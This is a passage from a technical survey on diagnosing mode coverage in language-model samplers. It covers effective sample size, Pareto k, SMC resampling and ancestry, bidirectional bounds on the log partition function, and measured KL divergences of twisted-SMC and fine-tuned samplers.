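Mousavi and Elvira ran a controlled test with a five-peaked target. They drew samples from five bell curves, placing one on each peak in one condition and all five on the same peak in the other. The standard ESS was 79% with all peaks covered and 73% with only one. The maximum-weight ESS, supposedly the most cautious of the three, rose from 20% with all peaks covered to 54% with only one. Their own measure estimates how many of the bell curves contribute something distinct, and it correctly fell from 5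 to 1. But it counts distinct parts of the sampler, not modes of the target. In another test, six curves sat in two groups and the measure gave 2, which would not tell a researcher who didn't know the target had five peaks that three were missing.

ESS falls when a sampler reaches every mode in the wrong proportions and the draws include all of them, but it is a poor guide to how much probability is misplaced. Xu measures missing probability by M, the total variation distance between the target's and the sampler's shares of the modes. Xu built samplers that were exact within each of 32 modes but had distorted shares. One flattened the distribution by raising each share to the power 0.25 and rescaling, and had M = 0.48 and an ESS of 34%. Another sharpened it by squaring the shares, and had M = 0.42 and an ESS of 16%. The sharpened sampler misses less of the target but has a lower ESS, because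 squaring almost empties the smallest modes and χ² heavily penalizes large ratios of target to sampler probability.

### Estimating ESS from target samples

A few exact samples can remove the problem. Because q(y)w(y) = Zσ(y), the average squared weight over the sampler equals Z times the average weight over the target. The ESS as a fraction of n is therefore Z divided by the average weight of target samples, and the average of 1/w over target samples estimates 1/Z. Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory*, combine these facts into an estimate that doesn't require Z:

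ESS/n ≈ m² / (Σw_i × Σ 1/w_i), with m texts y_i drawn from σ

Ten target samples in the toy case would typically include three about the blinds. For q2, the weights then add up to 189.9 and their reciprocals to 5.0, so the estimate is 100/(189.9 × 5.0), or 10.5%. The chance that none of the ten is about the blinds is under 3%. For q1, a single sample about the blinds has infinite weight, which makes the ESS zero. When φ is zero for some texts, target samples never include them, so the result must be multiplied by the sampler's rate of acceptable output.

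In *Gradients should stay on Path*, Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022) call the estimate from the sampler's draws "reverse" and the estimate from target samples "forward". They trained flows to generate the path of a particle that can sit in either of two wells, so the target has two modes. The table shows five-run averages for the standard method of lowering reverse KL and one of their methods of lowering forward KL.

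| Steps in the path | Reverse-KL training: reverse ESS | Reverse-KL training: forward ESS | Forward-KL training: reverse ESS | Forward-KL training: forward ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

At 64 steps, both flows look excellent by reverse ESS, but their forward ESS is zero. Training on forward KL did not prevent this failure, probably because Vaitl and colleagues estimated that divergence by reweighting the flow's own samples. Once the flow stops sampling a mode, that mode no longer contributes to the training signal.

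Forward ESS takes little extra work for a fine-tuned language model once exact samples exist, because the model can compute q(y) for any text. It is impractical for SMC because SMC's output probabilities are intractable.

### What happens when a rare draw arrives

Hackett and colleagues defend ESS. They agree that a sampler's own draws cannot reveal a mode it never reaches, but they argue that a flow gives every region some probability. With enough draws, one will therefore come from the rare region with an enormous weight, and the ESS will fall to near zero. In their view, this correctly indicates that the sampler is unsafe to use for weighted estimates.

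Their example is a flow that models a physical field on a 10-by-10 grid. In a million draws, the ESS seemed to settle at about 0.7 as they included increasingly large weights, until two draws with very large weights pulled it down. The larger of these weights halved the ESS by itself. An ESS estimate from 1.28 million target samples was close to zero. They recommend drawing until the estimate stabilizes and treating large differences between batches as a sign that the true ESS is low.

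Their argument applies to language models too. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text a nonzero probability, so q1 is an idealization unless the decoder blocks some tokens. Decoders often do this, for example by enforcing a grammar or sampling only from the most probable tokens.

The main difficulty is the number of draws needed. A researcher needs about 3/ε draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a mode that the sampler writes with probability ε. That is 300 draws for q2, but three million if the sampler writes about the blinds once in a million texts. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues count a region as dropped when q is below a small fraction of σ there, in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023). They explain that the threshold has to be relative because, when probability is spread over a huge number of possibilities,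 even a perfect sampler gives each one a tiny probability. For the same reason, a low q(y) for a long text is no evidence of a dropped mode unless σ(y) is much higher.

Even a correct ESS can mislead about coverage. The flow that Hackett and colleagues studied reached both peaks of its target. The heavy weights came from the thin region between them, and only about 0.05% of the target's probability had weights above five times the average. A toy example shows how so little probability can lower the ESS. Suppose a sampler is perfect except for one mode that should appear in 0.1% of texts but appears once in ten million. That mode contributes 0.001²/0.0000001 = 10 to 1 + χ², so the ESS is about 9%, which is lower than the ESS of q2, even though q2 misplaces 29% of the probability. A low ESS therefore doesn't show that much of the target is missing, and the ESS computed from a sampler's draws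 can be high even when most of it is.

### Searching for modes the sampler missed

Xu argues that detecting a missing mode is easier than sampling it, because one point in the mode and an estimate of its size are enough. The proposed check never uses importance weights. It works in continuous spaces as follows:

1. Start an optimizer from many random points and climb to peaks of the target density. After an ordinary gradient method, a second stage uses curvature to locate each peak precisely and merge duplicates.
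2. Estimate each peak's probability from its height and curvature, as if it were a bell curve, and rescale the estimates to add up to one.
3. Draw samples from the trained sampler and assign each to the nearest peak, measuring distance relative to the peak's width. The estimate of M compares the two sets of shares.

A further test of whether the search was thorough compares the full search with one that uses a quarter of the starting points. The check's estimate passes only if the number of peaks and their total probability both grow by less than 10% from the smaller search to the full one, and peaks found from just one starting point hold less than 5% of the probability.

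Xu tried the check on three targets with known answers, using four search sizes and five random seeds, for 60 runs in total. The check accepted 16 of its estimates of M, and 15 of these were within 0.01 of the true value. It also rejected at least 11 accurate estimates. With 256 starting points, the check took 2.7% as much computation as training the sampler, and the average error was at most 0.02 on every target.

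One wrong acceptance in 16 is too little data to establish an error rate, and Xu didn't test the thresholds on new kinds of targets. The search can also miss a mode that has a large probability if few starting points lead to it. If one starting point in a thousand leads to a mode, 1,024 starting points will all miss it 36% of the time, and the thoroughness test can't detect this because the smaller search missed the mode too. Xu proves that no method of this kind can rule out an unseen mode after finitely many evaluations. On a cluster of 13 atoms, whose energy landscape has roughly 1,500 local minima, the check failed at every temperature where the probability was spread over several minima.

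Text has no curvature, and Xu states that the check does not apply to discrete spaces, but parts of it could still be adapted to text. Researchers could replace the optimizer with a varied search for texts with high p0(y)φ(y), using different prompts, other models or human writers. They could assign the sampler's draws to modes under any fixed rule, and the thoroughness test would work unchanged.

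Estimating each mode's probability is the hard part. In Xu's method, an error that multiplies every peak's estimate by the same factor cancels when the estimates are rescaled. But in text, one solution might have a single acceptable wording and another might have thousands. Using the probability of the best wording would then underestimate the two modes' probabilities by very different factors, so the errors would not cancel.

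A simpler test is to compute weights for texts that the sampler didn't produce. For example, "draw the blinds", written by a person, has a weight of 60 under q2, while the sampler's own texts typically have weights of 1.41. This is strong evidence that q2 produces it too rarely. The evidence is weaker for long texts, because an unusual wording can have a high weight even if the sampler covers the mode well. Xu originally tested single points in a similar way but abandoned the test after it rejected modes that the sampler did cover. Several wordings of the same solution, all with weights far above those of the sampler's draws, would be more convincing.

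### How many draws importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL(σ‖q)) draws are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates. A forward KL of 5 nats requires about 150 draws, 10 nats about 22,000, and 20 nats nearly 500 million.

For q2 the rule gives exp(0.778), or about two draws, which is clearly too few. The full theorem, restated in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), explains why. Let L = KL(σ‖q). With n = exp(L + t) draws, the average weight has an expected relative error, as an estimate of Z, of at most

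exp(−t/4) + 2 × √P_σ[ log(σ(y)/q(y)) > L + t/2 ]

where P_σ is the probability under the target. The blinds have a log-ratio of log 30 = 3.4 and make up 30% of the target. Until L + t/2 reaches 3.4, the second term is 2√0.3 = 1.1, so the bound allows an error of over 100%. It becomes useful at t ≈ 5.2, which corresponds to about 410 draws, where it guarantees an error of at most 27%. The simple rule works well only if most target texts have log-ratios close to the average. With one badly neglected mode, they don't.

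The sample size required using χ² is at least as large as that using KL, and can be much larger, since 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL). *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. This is consistent with Hackett and colleagues' observation of flows with a near-zero ESS but an unremarkable forward KL.

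Both requirements depend on divergences from the unknown target. Estimating the requirements from q's own draws gives too small a number whenever the draws miss a mode, and for q1 the estimate would be a single draw.

### Pareto k

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights to predict the even larger ones that the sample has not yet included. The distribution's shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail thins out. Far into the tail, the fraction of weights above w is proportional to w^(−1/k), so doubling w leaves a quarter as many weights above it when k = 0.5 and half as many when k = 1. If the tail continues indefinitely, the weights have infinite variance when k ≥ 0.5 and an infinite mean when k ≥ 1.

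*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applies Pareto smoothed importance sampling to approximate Bayesian inference. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest min(n/5, 3√n) of n weights, which is 20 weights for 100 draws and 300 for 10,000. It then replaces these weights with their expected values under the fitted distribution to make estimates more stable. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) explains the usual rule that errors are probably small when the distribution's estimated shape parameter, k, is below 0.7. It adds that adjusting the weights cannot fix the estimates if the sampler is too far from its target.

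Pareto k can give an earlier warning than ESS if weights become gradually rarer as they get larger, because the moderately large ones show the trend. It can't help if there is a gap between the ordinary weights and the very large ones. A batch from q2 without the blinds has 100 identical weights, and no curve fitted to them could predict a weight of 60. Dropped modes in text may often look like this, since a sampler can write one kind of solution often and another almost never, with nothing in between.

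### Why long texts make the weights uneven

The log-weight of a text adds up over its tokens:

log w(y) = log φ(y) + Σ_t log[ p0(y_t | y_{<t}) / q(y_t | y_{<t}) ]

If each token contributed an independent factor to the weight, and each factor alone reduced the ESS to a fraction r of n, then T tokens would reduce it to r^T of n. With r = 0.99, the ESS is 37% of n after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. Real tokens are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. When q is the base model, the sum disappears and only differences in φ make the weights uneven. But a trained sampler that differs slightly from the target at every token will usually have very uneven weights on long texts. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tracking physical systems such as the weather, where the number of particles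 needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

At this point the estimated ESS is no longer informative, because it can never be less than 1. With 1,000 draws and a true fraction of 0.004%, the population formula gives an ESS of 0.04, so an estimate of 2 or 3 would be much too high.

In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) trace the source of uneven weights when the target is proportional to p0(y)^α with α above 1, which is a reward tilt with φ = p0^(α−1). They prove that the best way to propose tokens without looking ahead is to sample at temperature 1/α. The weight update at each step then depends on the preceding text but not on the token picked. Before any resampling, the log-weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the model's uncertainty at each step, measured by Rényi entropy. With α = 4, if two 500-token texts differ in average uncertainty by 0.01 nats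 per token, one weighs about three million times as much as the other.

### Resampling and shared ancestry

SMC methods prevent this by resampling before the weights become too uneven. Azizi and colleagues calculate the ESS of the particles after every token and resample when it drops below a threshold, which makes all the weights equal again. This returns the ESS to its maximum without making the particles any more varied, because the number of copies of each particle now represents what its weight did before.

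Suppose one of ten particles has 91% of the weight and the others have 1% each. The ESS is 1.2. Resampling produces about nine copies of the heavy particle and one copy of another, and the ESS is then 10. A single text still dominates, but this is now visible in the particles' ancestry rather than in their weights. If a fraction a_j of the particles descends from ancestor j, the effective number of ancestors is 1/Σa_j². Here it is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2, about the same as the ESS before resampling.

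The ESS before resampling can also fail to reveal a lost mode. In the toy case, ten particles weighted by the ideal twist (1 for "open", 6 for "turn" or "draw") have an ESS of 20²/80 = 5 if eight are "open", one is "turn" and one is "draw". The ESS is also 5 if eight are "open" and two are "turn". It rises to 10 after resampling in both cases, even though no particle's text will ever mention the blinds in the second.

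The number of distinct ancestors can shrink even when the weights are always equal. If an algorithm picks 32 particles at random from the current 32, with replacement, after every token, all the survivors descend from a single particle about 60 tokens earlier, on average, even though the ESS is 100% throughout. This is one reason to resample only when the ESS is low, and to use resampling schemes that copy each particle exactly once when the weights are equal.

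Shared ancestry is easy to check. The program records each particle's parent whenever it resamples, then traces the final particles back and counts the distinct ancestors at each position in the text. Thirty-two final texts may have different last paragraphs but identical first paragraphs. One text from each of 32 independent runs is therefore much better evidence about coverage than 32 texts from one run.

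## Lower and upper bounds on the log partition function

The effective sample size depends on how even the importance weights are, not on their size. In the toy case of cooling a room, every text from q1, the sampler that never writes about the blinds, has a weight of 1.4. An exact sampler's weights would all be 2, the value of Z. Comparing q1's weights with Z would show that q1 is missing something, but nobody knows Z for a realistic target. Researchers can instead bound log Z from below and above. The gap between the bounds then limits how far a sampler's output can be from the target σ.

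### One draw

Because p0(y)φ(y) = Zσ(y), the log-weight of any text that q can write is

log w(y) = log Z + log(σ(y)/q(y))

Averaging this over texts from q, and then over texts from σ, gives

E_q[log w] = log Z − KL(q‖σ)

E_σ[log w] = log Z + KL(σ‖q)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average over q is a lower bound on log Z and the average over σ is an upper bound. The lower bound is the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective divided by β. Estimating the upper bound requires exact samples from the target, for example from rejection sampling or joint simulation.

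The sampler q2, which writes about the blinds 1% of the time instead of 30%, has weights of 60 for the blinds and 1.414 for everything else. Its bounds are

lower: 0.99 × log 1.414 + 0.01 × log 60 = 0.384

upper: 0.70 × log 1.414 + 0.30 × log 60 = 1.471

The true value, log 2 = 0.693, lies between the two bounds. The gap between them is 1.087 nats, the sum of q2's reverse KL (0.309) and forward KL (0.778). Subtracting one bound from the other cancels log Z, so this sum can be measured without knowing Z.

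### K draws

More draws bring the bounds closer together. The average weight of K draws from q is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is too low on average, because a logarithm falls further when the estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount. The average of log[(w_1 + … + w_K)/K] over many batches is therefore still a lower bound. The upper bound uses the same calculation, but with an exact target sample in place of one of the K draws in each batch. With K = 1, both reduce to the one-draw bounds.

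| K | Lower bound for q2 | Upper bound for q2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 1.471 | 1.087 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.954 | 0.448 |
| 100 | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.008 |

The bounds converge to the same value as K grows if q gives nonzero probability to every text that σ does. With q1, the lower bound is 0.336 at every K. The upper bound is infinite at every K, because an exact sample about the blinds has zero probability under q1 and therefore infinite weight.

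The gaps for larger K apply to a sampler that draws K texts from q2 and returns one of them, picked with probability proportional to its weight. The distribution q2 itself is as far from σ as before.

### Adding resampling

SMC updates the weights after every token. If a particle's prefix s grows by the token v, its incremental weight is

w_t = [p0(v | s) / q(v | s)] × [ψ(sv) / ψ(s)]

where ψ is the twist function, set to 1 for the empty prefix. At the last token, the true potential φ replaces ψ(sv). Zhao and colleagues estimate Z by averaging the incremental weights over the K particles at each position and multiplying the averages together:

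Ẑ = Π_t (1/K) Σ_k w_t^k

Let Z_t be the sum of p0(s)ψ(s) over all prefixes s of length t. The average incremental weight at position t estimates Z_t/Z_{t−1}, and the product of these ratios is Z, so the product of the averages estimates Z. This estimate is unbiased however poor the twist is, because the last step uses φ. If the program resamples only when the weights become uneven, it instead multiplies each particle's incremental weights since the last resampling and averages those products.

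For an upper bound, SMC again needs an exact target sample, but resampling could delete it halfway through the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore reserve a place for it:

1. Pick one of the K slots at random and reserve it for the exact text.
2. At each position, put the exact text's next token in the reserved slot. For every other slot, draw a token from q given that slot's own prefix.
3. Compute all K incremental weights, including that of the exact text, and multiply Ẑ by their average.
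4. When resampling, reserve a new random slot for the exact prefix. Fill each of the other K − 1 slots by choosing among all K prefixes in proportion to their weights.
5. After the last token, record log Ẑ. Repeat with other exact texts and average the results.

In step 4, resampling may also copy the exact prefix into some of the unreserved slots, and those copies then continue with tokens from q. If the twist badly undervalues the opening words of one mode, ordinary SMC would usually drop the mode early, and the loss would not be visible in its weights. In an upper-bound run that starts from an exact text of that mode, the reserved slot keeps the text to the end, where φ gives it a very large incremental weight and the upper bound rises.

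### Why both gaps are KL divergences

The proof treats a whole run of SMC like a single text. Let S be a complete record of the run: every token drawn in every slot, every choice of which particle to copy, and the choice of which particle to output. The extended state space is the set of all such records. Let q_SMC(S) be the probability that ordinary SMC produces S, and let σ_SMC(S) be the probability that the upper-bound algorithm, whose output is the exact text, produces S.

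In the ratio of these two probabilities, every choice that both algorithms make in the same way cancels. The differences are all in the history of the output text y. Ordinary SMC has to draw each of its tokens from q and then select its prefix at each resampling step, with probability w_t(y)/Σ_k w_t^k. The upper-bound algorithm draws y from σ and places it in a random slot each time, with probability 1/K. So

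σ_SMC(S)/q_SMC(S) = σ(y) × Π_t [(1/K) Σ_k w_t^k] / Π_t [q(y_t | y_{<t}) w_t(y)]

In the last product, each factor equals p0ψ for the longer prefix divided by p0ψ for the shorter one. Everything in between cancels, which leaves p0(y)φ(y), or Zσ(y). The whole ratio is therefore Ẑ/Z, and

log Ẑ = log Z + log[σ_SMC(S)/q_SMC(S)]

This is the one-draw identity again, with the record S in place of the text and Ẑ in place of its weight. Averaging over the two kinds of run gives Proposition 5.1 of Zhao and colleagues:

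average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(q_SMC‖σ_SMC)

average of log Ẑ over upper-bound runs = log Z + KL(σ_SMC‖q_SMC)

The K-draw bounds are the special case with no resampling before the end.

### What a small gap certifies

These divergences compare complete records of runs, but users of a sampler care about the text it returns. The data-processing inequality connects the two: discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. If only the output text is kept from each record, the ordinary runs leave the output distribution of SMC, called q_out here, and the upper-bound runs leave exactly σ. Hence

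KL(q_out‖σ) ≤ log Z − (lower bound)

KL(σ‖q_out) ≤ (upper bound) − log Z

Adding the two lines cancels log Z. A gap of 0.1 nats therefore guarantees that the reverse and forward KL of the output sum to at most 0.1 nats, so neither exceeds 0.1 nats.

The gap can be much larger than the sum of the KL divergences it bounds. If a program picks one of 100 draws from q2 in proportion to weight, it returns a text about the blinds 24.3% of the time. The reverse and forward KL of that output add up to 0.016 nats, a fifth of the 0.079-nat gap. The rest of the gap comes from information the program discards, such as how many of the 100 draws mentioned the blinds.

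A small gap limits how much the sampler can underrepresent a large mode, but a small mode can still almost disappear. Applying the inequality to whether a text belongs to a given mode gives the minimum share of the output that mode can have. With a gap of 0.1 nats, a mode with 30% of the target's probability must make up at least 17% of the output, and a mode with 10% must make up at least 2.7%. A mode with 1% could fall to about one text in two million, because the forward KL multiplies its log-ratio by only 0.01.

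The certificate applies to one text from each run, not to the set of particles in a run. In the toy case, if eight of ten particles begin with "open" and two with "turn", their average weight under the ideal twist is (8 × 1 + 2 × 6)/10 = 2. Ẑ then equals Z exactly, even though the run has lost the blinds. Other runs will include them, so one output from each of many runs can follow σ closely.

### Sandwiching in statistics

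The approach comes from statistics, where the partition function is often a marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its unknown quantities. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, explain that upper bounds are harder to get than lower ones because they require showing that no probability has been missed, while a lower bound requires only finding some regions of high probability. An exact sample helps because its chance of landing in a missed region equals that region's share of the target distribution.

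An older estimator, the harmonic mean, also gives an upper bound from exact samples, but the bound can be extremely loose because the method goes from the posterior to the prior in a single step. Grosse and colleagues used many small steps, with a version of SMC that starts from an exact sample given all the data and runs backwards, deleting one observation at a time. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues runs forwards with the exact text among the particles, so it requires almost no changes to ordinary SMC code.

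Grosse and colleagues had already noted that the gap between the upper and lower bounds limits the KL divergence between an approximate sampler and its target. They used the bounds to obtain reference values for three statistical models, then tested other estimators against those values. Researchers had often checked estimators by seeing whether they agreed with each other. Such agreement is weak evidence because, as the paper reports, very different algorithms can return nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

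### Error bars

Each bound holds only on average over runs, so a single run can land on the wrong side of log Z. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens. Ẑ has mean Z over lower-bound runs, so it exceeds aZ with probability at most 1/a. With a = e^b, this means that a lower-bound run is too high by b nats or more with probability at most e^(−b), which is about 5% for three nats. The mean of 1/Ẑ over upper-bound runs is at most 1/Z, so the same limit applies to the probability that an upper-bound run is too low by b nats or more.

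An error of three nats in log Z is far too large for checking mode coverage, since losing half of the target can add only 0.69 nats to the reverse KL. Both bounds therefore need to be averaged over many runs and reported with confidence intervals. For q2 with K = 100, twenty runs for each bound would give a measured gap of 0.08 ± 0.17 nats, so the measured upper bound would fall below the measured lower bound about one time in five.

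Confidence intervals can also be too narrow if the exact samples miss a mode. Suppose the sampler is q1, K = 1, and the researcher has one exact text. With probability 0.7 that text is not about the blinds, and both bounds equal 0.336. Twenty exact texts would almost certainly include one about the blinds, but would still have a 5% chance of missing a mode that holds 14% of the target's probability. If the sampler missed the same mode, the researcher could not detect the omission from the gap between the bounds, even by repeating the calculation many times with those twenty texts.

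### False certificates

The certificate requires an exact sample. Using the sampler's best output instead can save computation, but Grosse and colleagues warn that with approximate samples the harmonic mean is no longer an upper bound, and that it can be too low if the sampler missed an important mode.

In the toy case, if a researcher tests q1 and also takes the supposedly exact texts from q1, every weight is 1.4, so the lower bound and the false upper bound are both log 1.4 = 0.336. The gap is zero for every K and every number of runs, with no sampling error, so q1 appears to match σ perfectly. But q1 misses 30% of the target, and the true log Z is 0.693, more than twice the supposed upper bound.

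Using q1's texts in this way replaces σ with q1 in the upper bound, so the gap compares q1 with itself. The substitution is less obvious when the stand-in texts come from a long Markov chain or a larger run of the same SMC algorithm, but the effect is similar if the stand-in and the sampler under test miss the same modes. For targets they can't sample exactly, Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by stating that they can't compute an upper bound and showing only example outputs.

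Lower bounds from other samplers can expose a false certificate, because log Z does not depend on the sampler. In the toy case, the untrained base model is enough. Its weights are the potentials, so its one-draw lower bound is 0.2 × log 6 = 0.358, which is higher than the supposed upper bound of 0.336. But if every available sampler misses the same mode, their lower bounds will all be too low to reveal a contradiction.

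### A rare-event experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds using rare toxic stories. TinyStories, a language model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, wrote ten tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". The potential was 1 if a classifier rated the result more than 99% likely to be toxic and 0 otherwise, so log Z is the log probability that the model produces such a result.

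They compared drawing tokens from the base model with drawing them from the twist-induced proposal, which picks the next token v with probability proportional to p0(v | s)ψ(sv). With the second proposal, the twist affects the choice of tokens as well as the resampling. They ran each proposal with and without resampling, for a range of K. Each point in the results is an average over 20 runs with a 95% confidence interval, and each upper-bound run used a randomly selected exact sample.

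| Proposal | Resampling with learned twists | Result as K grows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | no | lower bound generally stays near −36 |
| Base model | yes | both bounds eventually become tight |
| Twist-induced | no | tight at a K orders of magnitude smaller |
| Twist-induced | yes | about the same as without resampling |

Without resampling, the base model generally failed to write a single qualifying story, so every weight in the batch was zero. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Zhao and colleagues added 10^−16 to the potential. The plateau at −36.8 is the natural logarithm of this constant, so it doesn't measure how rare toxic stories are. With 10^−20, the plateau would have been at about −46.

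Suppose the base model writes one qualifying story in 300,000 draws, so that log Z = −12.6. A batch of 1,000 then has a 0.3% chance of containing one. If it does, the estimate of log Z is log(1/1,000) = −6.9, which is far too high. Otherwise it is −36.8. The estimate of Z is unbiased only because rare, very large overestimates balance many values near zero. The upper bound is also loose. A batch with one exact story and 999 ordinary ones usually gives −6.9, and the bound gets close to −12.6 only when K is in the hundreds of thousands.

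Resampling with the learned twists helps because later tokens then mostly extend prefixes that could still qualify. The twist-induced proposal does nearly all the steering as it samples each token, so resampling has little left to correct.

The result is stronger evidence of coverage than it may seem, because the exact samples came from rejection sampling on the base model, which doesn't involve the twists. If the sampler had neglected a large mode, the upper bound would probably have been higher. Training of this kind could easily settle on the first few sorts of toxic story it finds, since the twists were trained with approximate target samples from the sampler itself. Training also had no signal until the base model happened to write a qualifying story, which at one story in 300,000 would take about 300 batches of 1,000. With 20 runs per point, smaller modes could still have been missed.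 Ten tokens is also very short, so the experiment doesn't show that the bounds would become tight for a whole story.

### Objections

Golowich and colleagues give several reasons for not using these bounds in their study of SMC. The bounds are only guaranteed to be tight if SMC is already accurate. They are upper bounds on the KL divergence and may be far from its true value. They apply only to SMC, so they can't be used to compare it with other methods. With the numbers of particles in those experiments, the output was also not close enough to σ for a distributional guarantee to be realistic.

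The first two points are correct, and they mean that the test can confirm accuracy but can't refute it. A small gap with exact samples shows that the output is close to σ. A large gap might mean that SMC is inaccurate, or that the complete records differ greatly while the output texts hardly do. For a single draw from a sampler with computable probabilities, however, the gap equals the sum of the two divergences, so a large gap does prove a mismatch.

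The accurate SMC run does not have to be the one under test, which makes the requirement easier to satisfy. A researcher can run SMC once with a very large number of particles, enough for the bounds to meet, and use the resulting log Z to evaluate runs with fewer particles. If 32-particle runs have an average log Ẑ that is 0.2 nats below log Z, the reverse KL of their output is at most 0.2 nats.

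On the prompt-switching task of Golowich and colleagues, even this is unnecessary, because Z is known to be 1. They prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output and σ is at most half the average of |Ẑ − Z|/Z. Because the mean of Ẑ is Z, its overestimates and underestimates balance, so this bound equals the average shortfall, max(0, 1 − Ẑ/Z). Each shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so 200 runs would estimate the average with a standard error of at most 0.035. For the program that picks one of 100 draws from q2, the bound is 0.107, and the true distance is 0.057. If nearly every 32-particle run gave an Ẑ close to zero, as Golowich and colleagues expected, the bound would be close to 1 and establish nothing about the distance, but reporting it would have tested their expectation.

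The objection about comparisons is partly right. The bounds also apply to importance sampling, but a gap of 2 nats for SMC and 5 for importance sampling doesn't show that SMC's output is closer to σ, because the slack may differ. Best-of-n has no weights that average to Z, so the bounds don't apply to it. Golowich and colleagues instead used a log-probability discrepancy, which doesn't require such weights.

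### Using log Z to score other samplers

For samplers whose text probabilities can be computed, such as fine-tuned language models, comparison is straightforward. Once tight bounds have established log Z, the one-draw identities give

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − E_q[log w]

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log w] − log Z

Zhao and colleagues use a single estimate of log Z for all the methods they compare on a task. If that estimate is 0.1 too high, every reverse KL is 0.1 too high and every forward KL is 0.1 too low, so the ranking of the methods in each direction doesn't change.

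In some cases, the bounds also let us compare a fine-tuned model with SMC. If SMC's reverse KL is at most 0.1 and the fine-tuned model's measured reverse KL is 1, then SMC is closer to the target in reverse KL. If the upper bound for SMC is 5 instead, the comparison is inconclusive.

A lower bound on log Z is useful even when no exact samples exist. Since log Z is at least as large as the bound,

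KL(q‖σ) ≥ (lower bound on log Z) − E_q[log w]

The lower bound can come from any other sampler. In the toy case, 100-draw batches from q2 give a lower bound of 0.654 on the log partition function, and q1's average log-weight is 0.336, so q1's reverse KL must be at least 0.318. Because q1's weights are all equal, the whole discrepancy must come from texts that q1 never produces. These texts make up at least 1 − e^(−0.318), or 27%, of the target distribution, and their true share is 30%.

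## Measured KL divergences of trained and particle samplers

A sampler's reverse KL is log Z minus the average log-weight of its own texts, and its forward KL is the average log-weight of target texts minus log Z. An error in the estimate of log Z therefore shifts the two in opposite directions. For q2, the toy sampler that produces texts about the blinds 1% of the time instead of 30%, an estimate that was 0.1 too high would raise the reverse KL from 0.309 to 0.409 and lower the forward KL from 0.778 to 0.678.

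### Which samplers allow the calculation

The weight w(y) contains q(y), so both calculations need the probability that the sampler writes a given text.

| Sampler | Probability of a given text | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (PPO, GRPO, DPG, GFlowNet) | one pass through the model | both KLs |
| Twist-induced proposal, no resampling | one pass, with the twist computed for every possible next token | both KLs |
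| Importance resampling, SMC | a sum over all possible sets of particles | upper bounds on both KLs |
| Markov chain | a sum over all paths to the text | neither |

Estimating the forward KL, or a bound on it, also requires exact target samples. Decoding settings change q(y). If users sample from a fine-tuned model at a lower temperature, q(y) has to include that temperature, or the KL will describe a different sampler from the one they use.

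### Three comparisons in both directions

Zhao and colleagues measured six samplers on three tasks. In the first, TinyStories continues "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens, and the potential is a classifier's probability that the story is toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" for 10 tokens, and the potential is the probability that the result is a one-star review. In the third, an infilling task, TinyStories writes 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. All three potentials are positive for every text, which keeps the reverse KL finite.

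Two of the samplers are policies trained with PPO, which lowers the reverse KL, and DPG, which lowers the forward KL. The other four are twist-induced proposals, and they differ in how the twist learns:

- Contrastive learning fits the twist so that p0(s)ψ(s) matches the target's distribution over prefixes of every length, by lowering a forward KL at each length.
- The "RL" method penalizes violations of the recursion that links the twist of a prefix to the twists of its continuations.
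- SIXO trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts.
- FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will qualify.

PPO and DPG adjusted the base model's token probabilities with the same kind of network used for the twists, so no method had an advantage in capacity. The table gives the KL divergences in nats.

| Method | Toxicity: reverse | Toxicity: forward | Sentiment: reverse | Sentiment: forward | Infilling: reverse | Infilling: forward |
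|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| RL twists | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

For the toxicity and sentiment tasks, Zhao and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on log Z from 500 draws at a time and used the median midpoint over all methods and training runs as their estimate. They then averaged log-weights over 2,000 texts from each sampler and 2,000 exact target texts. Collecting the toxic stories by rejection sampling took several hours.

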